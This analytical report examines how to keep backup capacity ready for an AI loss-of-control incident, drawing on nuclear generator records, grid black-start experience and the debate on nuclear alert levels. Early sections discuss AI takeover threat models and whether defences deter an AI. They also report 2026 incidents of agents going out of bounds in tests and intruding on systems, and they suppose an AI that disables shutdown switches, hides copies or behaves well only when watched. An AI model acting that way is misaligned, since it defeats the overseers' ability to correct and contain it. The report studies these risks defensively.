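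To isolate the AI, CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no lasting connection back in. An AI in the office could then recommend a different pump speed, but somebody at the plant would have to set it. Some equipment now comes with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. The agencies tell owners to ask whether the product can work without continuous internet access, and to keep the ability to disable its AI features.

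The main weakness of the advice is that it is voluntary. Many water utilities had left controllers connected to the internet before the July 2026 attacks, despite repeated advice to disconnect them. The agencies also treat human oversight mainly as protection against an AI's mistakes. A system in which the AI only makes recommendations would be much harder to keep safe if the AI were trying to mislead the operator.

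### Whether visible preparations would deter an AI

Gruetzemacher claims that resilience could also deter an adversarial AI from attempting a takeover. An AI that sees strong defences and a credible threat of containment would be less certain of success and might decide not to try. Gruetzemacher accepts that deterrence cannot apply to accidents, and that a threat to shut down the power grid isn't credible if the shutdown would devastate the people making the threat.

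The deterrence argument depends on the AI having a long-term goal, knowing about the defences, and preferring to wait rather than risk failure. If a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed attempt 0, and the status quo some value *w* in between, the AI gains by trying when its chance of success is greater than *w*. Better defences that cut this chance from 30% to 5% would deter an AI whose *w* is 0.2, but not one that expects its developer to replace it next week, because waiting is then worth almost nothing and even a 5% chance is an improvement. Gruetzemacher notes that systems in this position may take significant risks, but doesn't reconcile this with the claim about deterrence.

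The 2026 incidents offer little evidence that obstacles lead an agent to abandon a plan. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the agents seem to have focused on completing their tasks, without any broader goal. The Hugging Face intruders kept going even though most of their actions failed, perhaps because failure had no consequences for them. An obstacle can stop such an agent, but the agent may have no broader plan to give up.

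Making response plans visible could also backfire, because an AI that learns how people intend to contain it might disable the shutdown switches first, hide copies earlier, or behave well until it was stronger. This is another reason to keep details such as maintenance schedules confidential.

To test the claim, researchers would have to separate deterrence from ordinary protection. They could give agents a task with a tempting out-of-bounds shortcut and independently vary how well the shortcut is protected and what the agents know about the protection. If two groups face the same barrier and the agents who know about it try the shortcut less often, the knowledge has deterred them. If agents try just as often but fail more, the barrier has protected the system without deterring them. In other runs, researchers should tell the agents that a new model will soon replace them, to test the case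 in which deterrence ought to fail.

In AISI's July test, 21% of the Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds. Researchers would need about 170 independent runs in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from that rate to 10%. They would also have to check whether the agents had recognised the test, since an agent might avoid the shortcut only when it thought someone was watching. A clear reduction would show that current models respond to warnings about barriers in small tasks. It would be much weaker evidence about a more capable AI planning a takeover, which could have good reason to appear deterred.

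## Operating records: what keeping capacity on standby costs

Backup pumps, spare data centres and manual controls would help in a loss-of-control incident only if they worked when needed. Operators in other fields have kept capacity on standby for decades, and some record how often it fails to start. US nuclear plants start their emergency generators thousands of times a year, mostly as tests, and grid operators pay certain power stations to be ready to restart the grid after a blackout. Military planners have long argued about how ready for launch nuclear weapons should be.

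### Why faults stay hidden

When a pump that runs all day develops a fault, it stops and operators notice, but a seized bearing in a backup pump goes unnoticed until somebody tries to start the pump, either in a test or in an emergency.

Suppose a backup unit develops faults at a constant rate of λ per hour while it waits, and staff test it every τ hours and repair whatever they find. If the unit passed its last test t hours ago, the chance that it has since failed is about λt, as long as that number is small. The chance climbs steadily from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next, so the average over the whole interval is half the maximum:

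average unavailability ≈ λτ/2.

With λ = 0.0001 per hour and a test every 730 hours (one month), this gives 0.0001 × 730/2 = 0.0365, or about 3.7%. If an emergency came at a random moment, there would be about a 1 in 27 chance that the unit had already failed. Weekly tests would cut the figure to 0.8%. With yearly tests, λτ is too large for the approximation, and the exact answer is about 33%.

An intruder who has read the test schedule can attack just before a monthly test, when the chance that the unit has failed is about 7%, twice the average.

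Many units can't respond to an emergency while staff are testing them, so testing also adds to unavailability. If each test takes the unit out of service for 4 hours, monthly testing adds about 0.5 percentage points (4/730) to its unavailability, and daily testing would add 17. This unit's total unavailability is lowest, at about 2.8%, with a test every 12 days.

### What a second unit adds

If either of two units can do the job, the reserve is useless only when both have failed. When their faults are unrelated and staff test both on the same day, the average chance of this is (λτ)²/3, or about 0.18%, which is one-twentieth of the chance for a single unit.

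Shared causes of failure can remove most of the protection that extra units provide. Two generators may draw on one fuel tank, or the same technician may have fitted the same wrong part to both. The table shows the average chance that every unit has failed, assuming monthly tests and the failure rate used above.

| Units, any one of which is enough | No shared faults | One fault in ten disables every unit | Every fault is shared |
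|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Two | 0.18% | 0.51% | 3.7% |
| Three | 0.01% | 0.37% | 3.7% |

In the middle column, a third unit barely helps, and no number of extra units would bring the figure below 0.37%. Staggering the tests helps more. If staff test the two units two weeks apart instead of on the same day, and check the other unit whenever they find a fault, they discover shared faults in half the time. This lowers the chance that both units have failed from 0.51% to 0.27% without adding a machine or a test.

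### Emergency generators at US nuclear plants

A reactor needs electricity for cooling even after it shuts down. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Operating Experience* (2025), American plants rely on 234 emergency diesel generators in case the outside supply fails. Federal rules require these on-site supplies to be independent, redundant and testable enough to work despite any single failure. These requirements cover both terms of the calculation above, hidden faults and shared faults.

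Idaho National Laboratory analyses the generators' record for the NRC. In *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, Ma (2023) found that tests account for over 95% of the times the generators have to start. A generator might pass a planned test and still fail in an emergency, so Ma separated out the real emergencies, in which a plant's safety equipment had lost its normal power. The table compares these with the 2024 totals from Ma's *System Study* (2025).

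| Failure | All demands in 2024, mostly tests | Real emergencies, 2003 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not start | 8 in 3,828 starts (0.21%) | 0 in 597 starts |
| Started but failed to take the load and run for an hour | 9 in 3,325 attempts (0.27%) | 1 in 347 attempts (0.29%) |
| Stopped after the first hour | 6 in 7,589 hours | 4 in 5,346 hours |

The two columns agree well, so tests appear to predict real performance. The evidence on starting is weaker than it looks, because zero failures in 597 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.5%, more than twice the rate in 2024.

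Generators were also out of service for testing or maintenance 1.44% of the time in 2024, about seven times the chance that one would fail to start. At these rates, a single generator that has to run for 24 hours has about a 3.7% chance of being out of service or failing during the run. This happens to match the figure for the invented unit, but nearly all of it comes from maintenance and from breakdowns after the engine is running, with little from hidden faults. A reserve that passes a brief start test every month may still not last through a long incident.

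Extra generators reduce the chance of a complete failure to start, but by less than they would if failures were unrelated. In that case, a third generator would make such a failure about 50 times less likely. In Ma's model of the whole emergency supply, the average chance is 0.092% at plants where one of two generators is enough, 0.039% where one of three is enough, and 0.026% at plants with four or more. The model includes faults that several generators share, but the three groups of plants also differ in design, so shared faults may not be the only reason extra generators help less.

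A generator that fails in an emergency will probably stay broken for the first part of it. Ma reports that staff recovered only one of every 15 failed generators. About 61% of unplanned outages lasted longer than 8 hours, and half lasted longer than 14.7 hours. These repair times come from ordinary operation because nobody has data on repairs under emergency conditions.

Averages can hide problems at individual plants. In August 2024 the regulator began a special inspection at the Donald C. Cook plant in Michigan, where diesel generators had failed four times in two years (NRC, 2024). One generator had failed a slow-start test that May, and NRC inspectors later found that the owner had not identified and corrected the defective equipment responsible. The λτ/2 formula assumes that staff repair what a test reveals. If they restart the generator and sign off the test without finding the fault,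 it remains into the next test interval.

Maintenance can also introduce faults. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that investigators blamed one fault on poor control of debris during a generator's maintenance outage in 2020. Maintenance can also coincide with other equipment failures. NRC records show that in 1993, a generator and a feedwater pump at the South Texas Project failed while another generator was out of service for maintenance.

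The nuclear figures are probably near the upper end of what standby equipment can achieve. Inspectors visit these generators, the industry pools its failure reports, and plants face penalties for neglect. A town with two water operators and one old diesel generator has none of these safeguards, and a company's spare servers may go untested for years.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity from the grid to run the pumps, fans and controls they use to start. A few, called black-start units, can start without it. After a complete blackout, each black-start unit energises a stretch of line leading to a larger station, which then starts and supplies others. Operators build several separate islands of working grid this way, then join them. They would have to use the same procedure to restore power after an emergency shutdown of generation, of the kind Gruetzemacher proposes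 for the worst AI incidents.

NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas*, the official investigation, describes how power stations failed during the freeze and the Texas grid's frequency fell below 59.4 hertz in the early hours of 15 February. Generators there are set to tolerate that for nine minutes, and the grid recovered after about four and a half. If the frequency had stayed that low for another four and a half minutes, about 17,000 megawatts of generation would have disconnected itself, and the whole grid might have gone dark and needed standby capacity to restart.

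Texas had 28 black-start units, counting alternates. At the moment of greatest danger, four were out of service or had failed to start and two could run only at reduced output, which removed 14% of the total black-start capacity. At some point during the event, 82% of the units had an outage, a reduction or a failed start, but that figure does not measure how many were unavailable at the same time. Since the grid never went fully dark, nobody knows whether the remaining units could have restarted it.

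The units' problems were linked to the emergency and to one another. All 28 units used natural gas as their main fuel, and the cold that was overloading the grid also froze equipment and interrupted gas supplies. Fuel problems affected 39% of the units and freezing affected 18%. This puts Texas partway towards the right-hand column of the earlier table.

A follow-up study by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets reliability rules for the grid (NERC) found that the restart plan had missed part of this. *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) reports that the Texas operator checked whether it had enough units using simulations that assumed gas would keep flowing throughout a blackout. But the gas industry needs electricity, so a blackout could cut off the gas needed to restart the grid.

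Some units could switch to oil stored on site, enough for 72 to 96 hours in some cases. FERC and NERC recommended testing that these units can start entirely on oil, since a test that begins on gas skips the oil start, the step most likely to matter. A transmission company also told them that some generator operators were unfamiliar with the control mode that a restart requires, in which one machine holds the frequency steady for its whole island. Required tests stop once the unit has energised a dead section of equipment. Some companies go on to energise the line and start the next power station, and have used the results to correct their plans. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) has since extended the review to the rest of the mainland US.

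Spain and Portugal had to restart their mainland grids after both went down completely at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, in Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E, attributes it to interacting faults that made voltages rise and generators disconnect in a cascade.

The first attempts at a black start failed, and some lines tripped repeatedly, according to Power Peak Digest's summary of the official factual report. By 15:30, eight islands were running in Spain. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22, nearly 12 hours after the blackout, and Spain's at 04:00. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), says it had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00.

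Iberia had advantages in restarting its grid that Texas lacked. ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain*, a notice from the EU energy regulators' agency, credits hydroelectric plants and connections to France and Morocco. Hydroelectric plants run on water stored behind their dams, and the neighbouring grids were still running. Texas has only limited links to its neighbours and could not have counted on them for a restart. Links to neighbouring grids would also be much less useful in an AI incident that shut down several countries at once.

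The final report on the Iberian blackout calls for black-start tests every three years, or after significant changes to voltage control or protection systems, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The tests after changes may prove more valuable than the scheduled ones. The hidden-fault formula assumes that faults arise at a steady rate, but an engineer can suddenly disable a reserve by changing a setting, and a scheduled test might not reveal the fault for years.

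### The debate on nuclear alert levels

Deciding how ready to keep nuclear weapons is especially hard because a mistaken launch and a failure to launch could both be disastrous. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 about 2,100 warheads were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all American or Russian. Crews can launch the American land-based missiles within minutes of an order. Britain keeps a submarine at sea but has said since 1998 that its missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire. Analysts believe that India and Pakistan store most of their warheads separately from their missiles.

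Readiness labels can mislead for missiles, as they can for servers. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other, but crews can restore the targets within minutes. The agreement changed what would happen if a missile launched by accident, but hardly lengthened the time needed to ready one for use.

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, made the best-known case for lower readiness with the physicists Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (1997). They argued that leaders who have only minutes to decide may launch in response to a false warning. They proposed measures that would take hours or longer to reverse, such as removing warheads or having technicians pin open a safety switch in each silo. Like the key on a pump controller, the pin would stop any remote command from starting the missile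 until someone visited the site. It would also prevent a launch by an intruder or a rogue crew.

Several false warnings are well documented:

- In November 1979, a training scenario appeared on live American warning displays as a large Soviet attack.
- In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced changing numbers of incoming missiles on American displays, and bomber crews started their engines.
- In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.
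- In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket, and officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached them.

Each alarm ended safely, which defenders of high alert take as evidence that the checks worked. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), however, the political scientist Scott Sagan studied American near-accidents using Perrow's theory of complex, tightly coupled systems, and concluded that the safety record owed more to luck than officials believed. The list of alarms can't show which side is right, because if a false alarm had led to nuclear war, few people would have survived to study it.

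Extra time should help with this kind of error, because people usually resolve it by comparing several sensors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff take 5 minutes on average to identify a false alarm, with the same chance of success in every minute. About 14% of false alarms would still be unresolved after 10 minutes, but about 6 in a million after an hour.

Critics reply that weapons that take time to re-arm create dangers of their own. *De-alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces* (Kathleen Bailey and Franklin Barish, 1999) argues that if two countries have disabled their missiles and a crisis begins, each has a reason to re-arm first and will see the other's preparations as a threat. Whichever finishes first can attack missiles that are still disabled. The US government's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review rejected lower alert rates because it concluded that they could give an adversary an incentive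 to attack before re-alerting was complete. In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), the economist Thomas Schelling applied similar reasoning to full disarmament. He expected countries to keep plans for rapid rearmament, so that every serious crisis would set off a race to rearm.

This objection is more serious for missiles in silos than for those on submarines. A disabled missile in a silo is a fixed target, but a submarine that an enemy can't find is safe whether its missiles need minutes or days, so Britain gives up less by keeping its submarine missiles at longer notice. Re-arming in a hurry also brings accidents. Sagan describes how, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, personnel at a base in Montana rushed the first Minuteman missiles into service and improvised around safeguards against unauthorised launch.

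Much of the case for keeping missiles at lower readiness also applies to AI. A controller that needs a key gives staff time to discover that an urgent request is false, though someone in a crisis may unlock it too soon. The risk of a race to re-arm mostly doesn't apply, because a utility that locks its pumps gives no rival an advantage. The utility also needs no treaty and has nothing to verify abroad. Pumps are useful without threatening anyone, whereas a missile deters only if the other side believes it will work.

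The critics' argument does apply to the tools people would use against an AI system. Like missiles in silos, clean data centres, defensive AI models and emergency communications are vulnerable if an adversary can find and disable them before people use them. The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 did this on a small scale by scheduling backup power supplies to switch off. Such tools need to be protected while on standby or kept where the adversary cannot reach them. For a data centre, that might mean a separate network and a power supply that only people on site can switch.

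### Everyday costs and their remedies

Keeping capacity on standby would cause most organisations smaller problems long before any emergency. Each problem has a familiar remedy, and most of the remedies involve activating some of that capacity.

| Cost of keeping capacity dormant | Usual remedy | What the remedy exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Computers miss updates while off | Start them regularly to update | Machines that an intruder can reach during the update |
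| Staff lose the skill of manual operation | Drills | A plant running without its usual automation |
| Starting in a hurry causes damage or mistakes | Keep equipment warm, or restart in stages | Equipment that is idle instead of off, or a longer outage |
| Money tied up in unused equipment | Share the reserve or rent it out | Several users needing it at once, or a reserve that is no longer dormant |

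A server that has been off for six months is missing six months of fixes for known flaws when staff need it. If a company turns on each reserve server for an hour a month to update it, the servers are exposed in the same way as the pump controllers during maintenance, and an agent that stays for a month can reach them all. The servers also install whatever is in the store that supplies their software, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents replaced a file in a store of this kind. Staff can update the servers on a separate network from a copy they have checked, but they then have to maintain that network too.

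Manual skill is also a dormant capacity, and it fails in the same hidden way. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people to handle the rare, difficult cases while removing the daily practice that would prepare them. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft had held up fairly well, but many had trouble tracking their position without the computer or recognising a failed instrument.

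For a waterworks, that would mean an operator who can still open the valve but takes longer to work out which one. Drills should therefore include diagnosis with some readings missing or wrong, as well as the physical steps. Ukrainian crews restored power by hand after both cyberattacks, but they worked on grids where manual switching was still part of the job.

AI may speed up the loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards, even though the doctors had used it for only a few months. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

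A drill has its own risk, because staff may make mistakes while running a live plant by hand. A simulator avoids this risk but can't reveal that a real valve has rusted shut. A utility could use the simulator for diagnosis and the real plant for a short drill on a day of low demand.

Fast starts strain equipment. A nuclear plant's diesel generator typically has to be ready within about 10 seconds. In 1984, US regulators moved to reduce the number of cold fast-start tests because the tests wore out the engines. Many plants keep the engine warm and its oil circulating, which makes it closer to idle than to off. Starting thousands of computers at once can also overload the services that check their logins. Restarting in stages prevents this but prolongs the outage.

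Idle equipment also ties up money that could go to equipment that earns revenue. At an invented price of $300,000 each and a useful life of four years, ten AI servers cost $750,000 a year whether or not anyone switches them on, so owners will be tempted to use them. Grid operators deal with this by paying for readiness. Even so, FERC and NERC report that the number of units applying for black-start contracts in Texas had fallen over time, and that the grid operator lengthened its contracts from two years to three to give owners more certainty. Several companies can share a reserve to reduce the cost to each. This works when their breakdowns are unrelated, but in an AI incident they might all need the reserve in the same hour.

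### How to test without opening a door

More frequent tests find faults sooner but switch equipment on more often, and the two effects can be compared as percentages. For the unit with the 3.7% unavailability, a 2-hour intrusion would have a 0.4% chance of overlapping with the hour-long monthly test, when we assume an intruder could command the unit. Testing every two weeks would cut unavailability to 1.8% and raise the chance of an overlap to 0.8%.

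The gain from the extra tests is about four times the loss, but the gain matters only when somebody needs the unit and the loss only when there is an intruder. If both failures did equal harm, the tests would be worthwhile unless intrusions were more than about four times as common as emergencies, which is probably not the case for a backup pump. The tests might not be worthwhile for a system whose misuse would do far more harm than its absence.

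Staff can often avoid the choice by cutting off outside access to a machine while they test it. For example, a technician can start a generator from its own panel with remote start disabled, and a company can boot a spare server on an isolated network.

Such a test covers only the parts it uses. If the emergency plan relies on starting the generator from a control room 50 kilometres away, a technician who starts it on site does not test the remote link. If the plan instead relies on someone driving to the generator, the test should begin with a phone call at an inconvenient hour, and the result should include the time they take to arrive.
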